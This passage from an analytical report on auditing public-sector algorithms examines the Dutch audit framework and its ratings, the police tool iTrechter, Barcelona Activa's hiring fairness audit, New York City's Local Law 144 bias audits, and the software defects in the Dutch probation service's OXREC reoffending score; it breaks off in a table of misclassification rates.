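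Auditors begin with seven general questions: what the algorithm is called, which work process it serves, whether it uses personal data, whether it learns, whether it advises people or acts alone, what technology it runs on and where its data come from. The answers determine which of the framework's 63 risks are relevant. A question about separating training data from test data, for instance, does not apply to a decision tree that officials wrote by hand.

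Each risk has a matching question. The table gives one example per theme, with evidence that an auditor could accept as an answer.

| Theme | Risks | An example of a risk | What the auditors ask | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | Outside experts build the algorithm and leave, and nobody else can control it | Has the agency recorded agreements with outside parties? | The contract, and reports on whether the vendor keeps to it |
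| Data and model | 24 | The model puts certain groups at an undesirable disadvantage | How does the agency make sure that its modelling choices create no bias? | A comparison of results for different groups |
| Privacy | 15 | The agency neglects its legal duty to assess privacy risks | Has it carried out a data protection impact assessment, if one is required? | A dated assessment that covers the current use |
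| IT management | 16 | Former staff can still get into the algorithm | Does the agency change access rights when people leave or switch jobs? | A list of accounts, compared with staff records |

The fifth theme, ethics, has no risks of its own. The auditors link many of the questions in the other four themes to four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability with transparency. For example, a missing comparison between groups counts against fairness.

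For each risk, the agency explains what it has done to limit it and supplies supporting documents. At least two auditors assess the answers, using the documents, interviews and what they observe during the interviews. They then send their assessment to the agency, consider its response and any new documents, and rate the measures again. The whole team discusses all the algorithms so that the ratings are consistent. The agency's response can correct mistakes. For example, the draft of the 2022 report stated that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, and the auditors deleted the passage when the office showed them one.

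The rating has three steps:

1. The auditors judge whether each measure against a risk is effective, partly effective or ineffective.
2. They rate the risk that remains as low, medium or high. If a measure is ineffective, the remaining risk starts at high, but the auditors can lower it because of the context or because other measures make up for the gap.
3. They decide whether the algorithm meets the framework. It fails if the remaining risk is high on even one of the most important elements.

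Suppose auditors apply this to the fraud score in Lena's city. Only two analysts are supposed to be able to change the score, but the city cannot produce a list of who has access. The auditors therefore treat the restriction as ineffective, and the remaining risk starts at high. The city then shows that a separate log records every change to the code and that a manager reviews the log each week, so the auditors lower the risk to medium. The city has also never compared how often the score flags different groups. No other control makes up for that, so this risk stays high and the score fails.

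The second step leaves much to the auditors' judgement, and another team might have left the first risk at high. Anyone who relies on such a rating should check why the auditors lowered each risk. It also helps to see the three levels separately. The published overview of the nine algorithms put medium and high risks in one category, so readers could not tell which risks were high.

A more important limit is that the evidence comes mostly from the agency. Some of the 63 questions are about results, such as whether the data contain undesirable bias. In 2022 the auditors answered these by looking for the organisations' own checks. Most organisations had done none, so the auditors could only report that they could not rule out bias. To learn more, they would have had to measure disparities from case records.

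### The catalogue of five audit offices

Shortly before the Dutch framework appeared, the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020), with a catalogue of questions and tests. It covers only machine learning models, from project management and data through model development to use in production and evaluation.

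Both documents cover governance, data quality and privacy. They differ mainly in the work they set out for auditors. An auditor with a legal or financial background can answer most of the Dutch questions with the help of an IT specialist. The catalogue also suggests technical tests, such as reproducing a model's results and comparing its errors across groups, which require data scientists and access to the model and its data.

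The Dutch framework is the better starting point for auditing all of a government's software, because most of that software is simple. For a machine-learning model that affects many people, the catalogue's tests can supply evidence the agency did not produce, which the framework lacks.

### Why six of the nine failed

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main reason for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
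| Driving licence authority (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Met the framework | |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Met the framework | |
| Inlichtingenbureau | Sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare benefits | Met the framework | |
| Benefits department | Assesses applications for rent allowance | Failed | IT management |
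| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed | IT management |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for pandemic support for businesses | Failed | IT management |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Several, including outsourcing without clear agreements |
| Migration directorate | Searches whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | Several, including outsourcing without clear agreements |
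| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed | Several, including no check for bias |

Three algorithms failed mainly because the organisations could not show that only authorised staff could access the data or change the code. This is dangerous because a clerk with too many access rights could alter how the state calculates pensions. But it is a fault in IT management, and the Algemene Rekenkamer notes that it had found similar faults across central government for years. A reader who sees only "failed" might wrongly conclude that the rent allowance algorithm treated tenants unfairly.

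The passport photo software had a more fundamental problem. An outside supplier had developed and managed it, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The National Office for Identity Data did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked properly. If the software rejected photos of people of one nationality more often, the office could not have found this out from the software itself.

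The police had collected more data than their crime forecast needed, including nationality, which they did not use in the calculations. The forecast learned from past records. If officers had once patrolled certain neighbourhoods more heavily, those records would contain more crime from there and the software could send officers back, but the police had not tested for this.

The pandemic support scheme's IT rating does not cover whether the agency decided applications correctly. The risk model approved low-risk applications automatically and passed the others to an official. The agency used its experience to improve later versions but never analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The auditors concluded that nobody could tell whether the agency was right to grant or refuse these applications.

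After the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the departments' own IT and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed the faults, and she was satisfied with their answers. But several organisations disputed the findings, and the auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

### The yearly audits since 2022

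The Dutch auditors now examine algorithms as part of their yearly audit of the ministries. Szabó (2025), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, told parliament that they were examining three that year, as in previous years. At that pace they would need about 40 years to examine 125 systems, so it matters a great deal which three they choose.

The three risk models in the 2025 reports were the benefits department's "personal guidance" model, a tax administration model that looked for a type of VAT fraud in which traders pass goods around in a circle, and a UWV model that looked for people who might have lost their jobs through their own fault. For the following round, the Algemene Rekenkamer announced audits at customs and the police, and it published the results in May 2026. Its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) rates the government's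 policy on export checks as mediocre and calls for improvements to the algorithm customs uses for those checks.

Some of the problems from 2022 have persisted. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the auditors reported that they often could not tell for certain who could change an algorithm's code or who had done so. They also did not always get the information they needed from subcontractors. IT management was better in financial systems, which they check when they audit the annual accounts. Regular audits may partly explain this, although agencies also have their own reasons to protect systems that move money.

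### The police tool iTrechter

The police audit of May 2026 covered iTrechter, a tool that searches sensor data for suspicious behaviour. The auditors examined how one team uses it on motorways and other main roads. A camera reads the number plate of every passing vehicle, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. If a vehicle fits a profile, the team gets a "hit". Officers decide from experience which hits to follow up, and they need more signs of suspicious behaviour than a single hit before they can use their police powers.

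The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) reports that the police fully or partly controlled most of the 48 risks the auditors checked. Before the police use a profile, several departments consider whether it is lawful and suitable, and a public prosecutor must approve it. No profile may run for more than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so they can correct mistakes quickly.

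The weaknesses were mostly in privacy and IT. Because iTrechter processes personal data on a large scale, the law required a data protection impact assessment. The police had not made one, nor had they made one for their crime forecast in 2022. The iTrechter software was out of date and at risk of breaking down for good, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years. They also could not fully show that the underlying IT systems were secure.

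The approval procedure had gaps too. According to the auditors' answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data in about half of the profiles examined. The approval form did not require officers to state whether they were allowed to use the data for that purpose. The procedure also did not cover indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

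Suppose a profile picks out vans that cross the border several times a week at night. To limit the risk of direct discrimination, the police leave out nationality and ethnicity and can give objective reasons for every trait they include. Yet most of the drivers the profile selects might be seasonal workers from one country. The police told the auditors that they tighten a profile when they notice it wrongly singles out a group, but they had no systematic way to detect this.

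They were also unlikely to notice it in their records, because the police did not track what hits led to for the profiles this team used. Nobody could establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. The auditors add that this was not general practice with iTrechter, so other teams may have better records.

Without the missing results, the favourable rating can't show how often a profile leads officers to evidence of a crime. Suppose two profiles each produce 1,000 hits in a year, after which officers stop 200 vehicles. With the first profile, they find evidence in 60 of the vehicles. With the second, they find it in only two, so they have stopped 198 drivers for nothing. Both profiles would get the same ratings because both have a clear purpose, a prosecutor's approval and an end date, and the officers might even prefer the second if its two finds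 were spectacular.

The rating is therefore good evidence that the police think about a profile before they use it and can explain who approved it. It does not show whether the profiles catch criminals or whether the burden of the stops is shared fairly. Without evidence of how often such profiles work, a prosecutor will also find it hard to judge whether a profile justifies the intrusion on drivers' privacy, which depends partly on that success rate.

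The Dutch framework includes questions about monitoring an algorithm's output and measuring its performance, but they are only a few items in a long list. In the version printed in 2022, two of the 63 risks concern naming conventions for user accounts and user groups, so in a count of controlled risks, good account names can offset a complete lack of results.

An audit office could solve this by requiring outcome records before it reaches any favourable conclusion about a system that singles people out. For iTrechter, the police would only have to record which profile produced each hit, whether officers stopped the vehicle and what they found. Until the police keep these records, the auditors could still rate the other risks, but they should state next to the overall result that nobody knows whether the tool works.

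## Setting the scope: the software alone or the whole decision process

The iTrechter auditors examined how one police team used the tool on main roads, so their favourable rating applies only to that team. Auditors set the scope before they collect evidence, and faults outside it will not appear in the report. The scope can be the model alone, the tool as configured (with the agency's own threshold, filters and cases) or the whole decision process.

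Suppose Lena Novak's city scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The average score is 40 in both groups, so an auditor who compares the model's averages finds no difference. But the women's scores are more spread out, so the tool flags 100 men and 150 women at the city's threshold of 60. Caseworkers phone everyone flagged, clear 50 of the men and 30 of the women, and stop payments to the other 50 men and 120 women. The women-to-men ratio is 1.0 for the average score, 1.5 for flags and 2.4 for stopped payments.

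A wider scope can also make a system look better. If the caseworkers had cleared 100 of the women, 50 people in each group would have lost their payments. An audit of the tool alone would still have reported a ratio of 1.5. That disparity would matter less, but it would still affect the women who had to wait for a phone call.

| Scope | What auditors need | What it costs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
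| The model | A working copy and test cases | Least, and one test can serve many agencies | The threshold, local data and everything staff do |
| The tool as configured | The agency's own records of scores or selections, with group data | More, because each agency needs its own audit | People who never reached the tool, and what staff did with its output |
| The whole process | Linked records of every step, staff instructions, files and interviews | Most, and it depends on records the agency may not keep | Which step caused a disparity, if some steps left no record |

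### Barcelona Activa's seven stages

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs an employment service whose staff use TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) describes her audit of the service, published in August 2026, as the first independent end-to-end fairness audit of a semi-automated hiring system at a public employment agency. She divides the process into seven stages, most of which left a gap in the records.

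| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | A documented procedure for checking the vacancy for discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns an analyst | Any way to compare one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3 | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | A record of the keywords |
| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | A record of the filters used, and access to the vendor's matching logic |
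| 5 | TalentClue returns profiles | A record of who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the results |

TalentClue's filters include sex and age. An analyst could therefore exclude every woman from a search in a few seconds, and nobody could later find out whether this had happened.

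The agency did have about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy and has a status, such as matched, shortlisted, discarded or hired. The audit therefore nominally covers the whole process, but it can measure only the points at which someone recorded a status. The EU research project that funded the audit also restricted it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell did not assess privacy or how reliably the platform finds suitable people.

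### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
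| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The mid-salary ratio is 7.43 divided by 9.45, or 0.786. For every 10,000 entries in each group, analysts shortlisted 743 women and 945 men.

Galdón-Clavell compares these ratios with the four-fifths rule, a threshold of 0.8 from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. The rule divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. EU and Spanish law contain no equivalent threshold.

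The four-fifths rule can flag a small gap and miss a large one. In Barcelona's mid-salary jobs, the shortlists failed the rule although the gap between men and women was only two percentage points. Four-fifths of the men's 945 per 10,000 entries is 756, so analysts would have met the rule by shortlisting 13 more women per 10,000. An employer that selects 90% of men and 75% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83, although the gap is 15 points. A report that gives only the ratio doesn't show readers how large the gap is.

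The clearest argument for a wide scope is that analysts matched women with lower-paid vacancies before shortlisting. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women's matches and €17,639 for men's. Women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. An auditor who tests only the shortlists takes these matches as given. If analysts considered women for receptionist jobs and men for technician jobs, every shortlist could be balanced while the women ended up with lower pay. But the data include no qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit cannot show whether the women and men in a sector were suited to the same jobs.

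People aged 55 and over were absent from the dataset, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A test of the tool would not have found this, because such a test covers only people whose data the tool receives. Galdón-Clavell leaves open whether they never registered, whether searches or employers' requirements excluded them, or whether someone cut them from the dataset. The gap begins so sharply at one age that it looks more like the result of a setting in a form or data export than of thousands of separate searches. The agency could probably settle this by checking whether its database contains anyone aged 60.

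### Weaknesses in the evidence

Galdón-Clavell argues that equal totals hid disparities that appeared when she broke down the data. But the totals are shares of hires, while the disparities are in shortlisting ratios, which come from a different stage. To show that a total hides a gap, she would have to compare all shortlisting with shortlisting by salary, or all hires with hires by salary. The paper gives an overall shortlisting rate for men (11.89%) but not for women.

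The shares are still enough to calculate an impact ratio. Women's share of hires divided by their share of registrations is 49.8 / 51.5, or 0.967. For men it is 50.2 / 48.5, or 1.035. The impact ratio from registration to hiring is therefore 0.967 / 1.035, or 0.93. If the overall ratio at shortlisting was, say, 0.85, employers must have hired shortlisted women about 1.1 times as often as shortlisted men. Perhaps analysts held women to a higher standard, so the women they shortlisted were stronger candidates. That would be an important finding, but testing it would require data on qualifications.

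The records of hires may also be too patchy to show parity, because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers. Its records of the previous step, forwarding candidates to employers, also look incomplete. The agency is supposed to send its shortlists to employers, but among Spanish candidates, 10.27% of entries led to a shortlist and only 0.518% had the status "forwarded to the employer", about one in 20 of those shortlisted.

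Repeated entries are another problem. If analysts match one woman with 50 vacancies, she appears in the data 50 times, and the paper's chi-square tests treat those entries as independent. Suppose 1,000 women appear 50 times each, and the results for any one woman have a correlation of 0.1. The standard formula divides the number of entries by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 50,000 entries provide only about as much evidence as 8,500 independent ones. The larger gaps might well remain significant in a corrected test, but the paper overstates the statistical significance of its results.

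The paper's gender counts are inconsistent. It reports that 24% of the 497,000 entries lack gender information, which would leave about 378,000 that have it, but it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, or at least 480,000 in total. Men's overall shortlisting rate of 11.89% is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, which is possible only if many of their entries have no salary band and were shortlisted at a higher rate. The salary ratios may therefore describe an unusual part of the data.

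The author also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. WIDE+'s *Increasing transparency as a strategy towards reducing discrimination* (2025) describes her as founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, a venture-backed firm that measures and corrects bias in AI tools. The paper recommends continuous monitoring, for which agencies could use outside evaluation providers. Her interest does not make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to be wary when she generalises from one agency and calls such hidden gaps "the rule, not the exception".

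The disparities at shortlisting are still worth investigating, but as Galdón-Clavell acknowledges, the data cannot show whether they come from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. Following every stage did not solve that problem, because there were no records from the stages where these causes could have been separated.

### A gap that shrank over time

Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. When both rates fall, the gap between them shrinks even if their ratio stays the same, so the ratios are more informative.

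If there were equal numbers of men and women, an overall rate of 18% with a gap of 6.5 points means that analysts shortlisted 21.25% of men and 14.75% of women, a ratio of 0.69. An overall rate of 9% with a gap of 1.3 points means that they shortlisted 9.65% of men and 8.35% of women, a ratio of 0.87. Women's chances improved relative to men's, but more than half of the narrowing in the gap came from the lower overall rate, which would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points even if the ratio had stayed at 0.69. The 2017 figure is less reliable than the others because the data begin in September of that year.

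An auditor would have reported a serious disparity from the 2017 data alone but only a modest one from the 2022 data alone. Pooling the five years would have hidden the change. The period covered is therefore as much a part of an audit's scope as the stages examined.

### A scope fixed by law: New York City

In New York City, the law sets the scope of hiring software audits. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The text refers only to "an employer or an employment agency", but Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, read it as covering city agencies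 as well as private employers. Enforcement began in July 2023, and New York State's comptroller has since called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The ratios cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must report the number of people in it and their selection or scoring rate.

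In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. Among groups defined by both sex and race or ethnicity, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selects 7 of 17. Even a narrow audit can therefore reveal a gap that doesn't appear in the totals. This group is so small, however, that one more selection would have raised its ratio to 0.90.

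The median is a poor substitute for an employer's real threshold. Suppose a city agency scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. The agency then interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, 15 men and 5 women, so the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The published audit would be correct but would not show the disparity in interviews.

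The law also leaves out much of the hiring process:

- Age, disability and pregnancy are not among the groups an auditor must compare.
- A score falls outside the law if it is one criterion among several and has no more weight than the others, unless it can overrule them. An employer who gives the score 49% and an interview 51% needs no audit.
- A formula whose inputs and weights people chose by hand is not covered.
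- Auditors do not have to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.
- Searching a bank of résumés or inviting people to apply does not count as screening, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains.
- The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a bad result.

The law also does not cover software that city agencies use for purposes other than hiring and promotion. For those tools, the city has relied partly on voluntary risk assessments and self-reporting by agencies, and it still has no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to analyse agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. It was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

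### Barcelona under New York's rules

An audit of the kind New York City's Local Law 144 requires would have measured shortlisting by Barcelona's system. New York's rule defines the selection rate as the share of people who move forward in the hiring process, and DCWP states that screening at any point in that process counts. The rule does not support Galdón-Clavell's claim that such an audit would have compared registrations with hires and found the system non-discriminatory.

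Based on the estimates above, an audit would have reported a ratio for women of about 0.69 using the 2017 data, well under four-fifths, and about 0.87 using the 2022 data. The law sets no pass mark, but the 2017 ratio would have given the agency good reason to investigate.

Both would have missed the differences by salary, working hours and age, because the law does not require them. They would also have left out non-binary candidates, whom analysts shortlisted in only 3.51% of entries. The law requires a comparison of men with women, and a group of 285 is far below 2% of the data in any case.

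It is also doubtful that New York's law would have applied to Barcelona. Under DCWP's definition, a person becomes a candidate only by applying for a specific position. Barcelona's analysts searched for people to match with vacancies, and Galdón-Clavell states that candidates did not choose their matches, although she also mentions a rising number of applications. A New York employer would not have needed an audit for any match that began with a search rather than an application. The law's more serious weakness is therefore that it covers people only once they have applied, when a search may already have determined who hears about the job.

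### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

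The researchers were mainly concerned about where the audits' data came from. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, even if they hire for different jobs and use different thresholds. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data instead. Auditors did so in 16% of the reports, and in one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which does not test the tool at all.

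In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x people have no recorded group, a group's lowest possible selection rate assumes that all x belong to it and that the tool rejected them all. The highest assumes that it selected them all:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

In the city's example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%, and 51.7% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded sex or race. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 26.6% (170 of 640) to 65.6% (420 of 640), depending on how many of them the tool selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

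Both extremes are unlikely. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that people with missing data belonged to the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the number of unknown cases.

### The compliance figures

According to Galdón-Clavell, Wright and colleagues found that only 5% of covered employers had posted audits and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. The original study does not support either claim as stated.

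In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, a rate of 5%. Nobody knows how many of those employers the law covered, because employers judge for themselves whether their software helps enough with a decision for the law to apply. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues therefore avoid calling the missing reports violations, and use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

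The 96% figure also doesn't match the researchers' own counts. They counted 386 impact ratios, nine of them below 0.8, so about 98% of the ratios were at least 0.8. That is a share of ratios rather than audits, and the difference matters because the 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 each. The nine low ratios could all have been in one report or spread over nine. The finding that almost all ratios are at least 0.8 is therefore compatible with the later finding that about half of audits contain a low one.

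Published audits may also show better results than unpublished ones. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

### The case for a narrow scope

Defenders of narrow audits can point out that every auditor does the same calculation. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by 11 auditors in one dataset only because the law prescribes the ratios. Even so, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the group with the highest selection rate is the reference. If auditors interpret a simple division differently, they will differ far more when each designs a study of an entire organisation.

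Narrow audits are also easy enough to repeat. Once the records exist, a small town could do the calculation in a spreadsheet every year. The Barcelona audit needed five years of data and the agency's cooperation, and its results appeared almost four years after the last entry in the data. If the agency had calculated a shortlisting ratio every year, it could have noticed the problem in 2018.

Finally, a fixed duty is easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a report exists, is less than a year old and contains the required ratios. Penalising an agency for studying its own process badly is much harder. Galdón-Clavell would let organisations justify their own methods and benchmarks instead of following a fixed procedure. Audits could then fit the system, but the organisations being audited would choose the standards they are judged by. New York's employers already decide whether the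 law applies to them, so nobody can measure compliance.

The main danger of a narrow audit is that people mistake it for a broad one. One vendor in the study by Gerchick and colleagues wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any biases. An auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Once a tool has a certificate like that, a manager has little reason to ask what happened before or after it made its selection.

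A better legal minimum would require the narrow calculation at every point where a person can drop out or lose something. In Barcelona, auditors would count, by group, the people who register, appear in search results, reach a shortlist, go forward to an employer and get the job. In Lena's city, they would count those who apply, receive a flag, have a payment stopped, lose the claim and win on appeal. Using the same calculation at each step would keep the work inexpensive and the results comparable, and would show where a disparity first appears. Auditors could then save interviews and file reviews for steps with a worrying ratio or no usable record.

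Agencies would have to start keeping records of filters, search results and final outcomes, which would account for most of the cost. The audit would still miss some faults. The program that averages Lena's annual earnings could harm every group equally and so produce excellent ratios, which is why someone also has to compare the calculation with the law. An agency that can afford only an audit of the tool should say so in the contract and require the auditor to list, next to the result, the steps, groups and years that nobody examined.

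## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

An audit result applies to the software, settings and people that the auditors tested, and an agency can run something different without noticing. A programmer may copy a number wrongly, or managers may lower a threshold after the test to flag more cases. The table gives an example from Lena Novak's city of each kind of difference, with a check that would reveal it.

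| What differs | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A programmer enters a weight of 0.5 where the vendor's manual has 5 | Recompute scores independently and compare them |
| Population | The vendor built the score on claimants in another country | Compare the two populations, then validate the score locally |
| Cases | The vendor designed the score for new claims, and the city also uses it for renewals | Compare the definition of each input and the stage at which staff use the score |
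| Age of the data | The score reflects the job market of 15 years ago | Repeat the validation with recent cases |
| Settings | The vendor tested a threshold of 70, and the city uses 60 | Log every version and threshold with dates, and test at the threshold in use |

Recomputing the scores is the cheapest check. Someone who did not work on the agency's software writes a separate version from the published formula, runs the same cases through both and compares the results. If the new version gives Lena a score of 58 instead of 64, the city should not have flagged her. Testing a random sample of cases will reveal most faults. If a fault affects 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case (1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95). The tester should also invent cases with unusual combinations of traits and scores close to the threshold. A perfect match shows that the software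 follows the formula, but the formula may still predict badly.

Local validation uses two measures to test the predictions on people the agency scored long enough ago to know what happened next. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score ranks people. For a reoffending score, the agency pairs each person who reoffended with each person who did not, and calculates how often the reoffender had the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks are at the right level. For example, among 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should reoffend.

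### A Swedish score in Dutch probation

The Dutch probation service commissioned a local validation before it adopted a new reoffending score, but then ran faulty software for seven years. The Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the service's three organisations from January to October 2025 and published its findings in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

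The score, OXREC, estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. A probation officer enters 13 details about the person, including age, sex, time in detention, income, drug abuse and a score for the neighbourhood. The software gives one percentage risk for any new offence and another for a violent one. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For violence, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%. Officers used OXREC about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, mostly for advice to prosecutors and courts.

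Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OXREC in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also uses it for suspects and for convicted people who never went to prison. At the service's request, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 before the Dutch launch in 2018. The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68, and the predicted risks were far too high. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners but reoffended less.

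The developers responded by lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same factor. This corrects the average but doesn't change the ranking. Suppose two equally large groups have predicted risks of 20% and 40%, but 10% and 35% of their members reoffend. Multiplying both predictions by 0.75 gives 15% and 30%. The average is now right, at 22.5%, but the first group's prediction is still five points too high, and the second group's is now five points too low. To fix that, the developers would have had to retrain the model on Dutch cases, which they did not do then or later.

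The definitions of 11 of the 13 input traits had also changed. In Sweden, a person counted as employed with at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children. The developers acknowledged that these differences may have made the predictions worse.

The service dropped two of the original's traits entirely: migration background, because using it would discriminate directly, and severe mental illness, because the Dutch data did not record it. The software now gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one, and assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness such as psychosis. Such substitutes can work for calculating a population's average risk, but they distort individual scores. People with psychosis get a risk estimate that is too low, and the officer cannot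 enter the diagnosis.

### Three defects in the software

The validation could not have caught errors in the service's own software, which its programmers had yet to put into use. The Inspectorate compared the program code with the published formula and found three defects that had been there since 2018:

1. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it overestimated the risk for people who had not been in prison and underestimated it for prisoners.
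2. It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners.
3. For general reoffending, it gave drug abuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowered the estimates for drug users.

The swap caused most of the error. The wrong weight for drug abuse had a smaller effect. In the type of model OXREC uses, a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w, so drug abuse should have multiplied the rate by 1.77, but the software multiplied it by 1.67. That would turn a risk of 40% into roughly 38%. The general reoffending estimates were off by an average of about five or six percentage points, and in some cases by more than 15.

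The second defect was harmless only because of the first. The software treated short-term prisoners as non-prisoners, but the swap then gave them the correct formula, the one for prisoners. If a programmer repairs only the swap, this group gets the wrong formula for the first time. The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's response to the inspection, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). The ministry mentions "some adjustments" but does not say whether they included the six-month rule. Testers should therefore rerun all their cases after every repair, including those that were correct before.

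OXREC's formula and weights are public, so a few hand calculations in 2018 would probably have exposed the swap. The service had too few software tests to detect it, and nobody was responsible for maintaining the algorithms as a whole.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the effect of the faults, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of OXREC's inputs, more than 2.9 million profiles. It calculated each profile's risk as the developers had intended and as the service's software did, with the defects and without the two missing traits, then compared the risk categories.

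| Category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

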